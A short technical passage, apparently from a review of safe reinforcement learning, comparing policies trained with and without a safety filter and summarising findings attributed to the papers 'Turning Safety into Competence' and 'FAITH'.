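If the filter will stay on during deployment, the policy's dependence on it matters less, and the policy can benefit from learning how the filter behaves. *Turning Safety into Competence* therefore uses the same filter in training and deployment, so that the policy learns strategies that avoid unnecessary corrections.

In *FAITH*, a policy that did not train through the filter had a lower task return because it had not adapted to the filter's corrections. It was also slightly less safe. The paper suggests that this policy proposed more unsafe actions, which filled the stored data and made it harder to learn a good filter. By contrast, a new policy trained through a finished, fixed filter did about as well as one that had learned alongside the filter.
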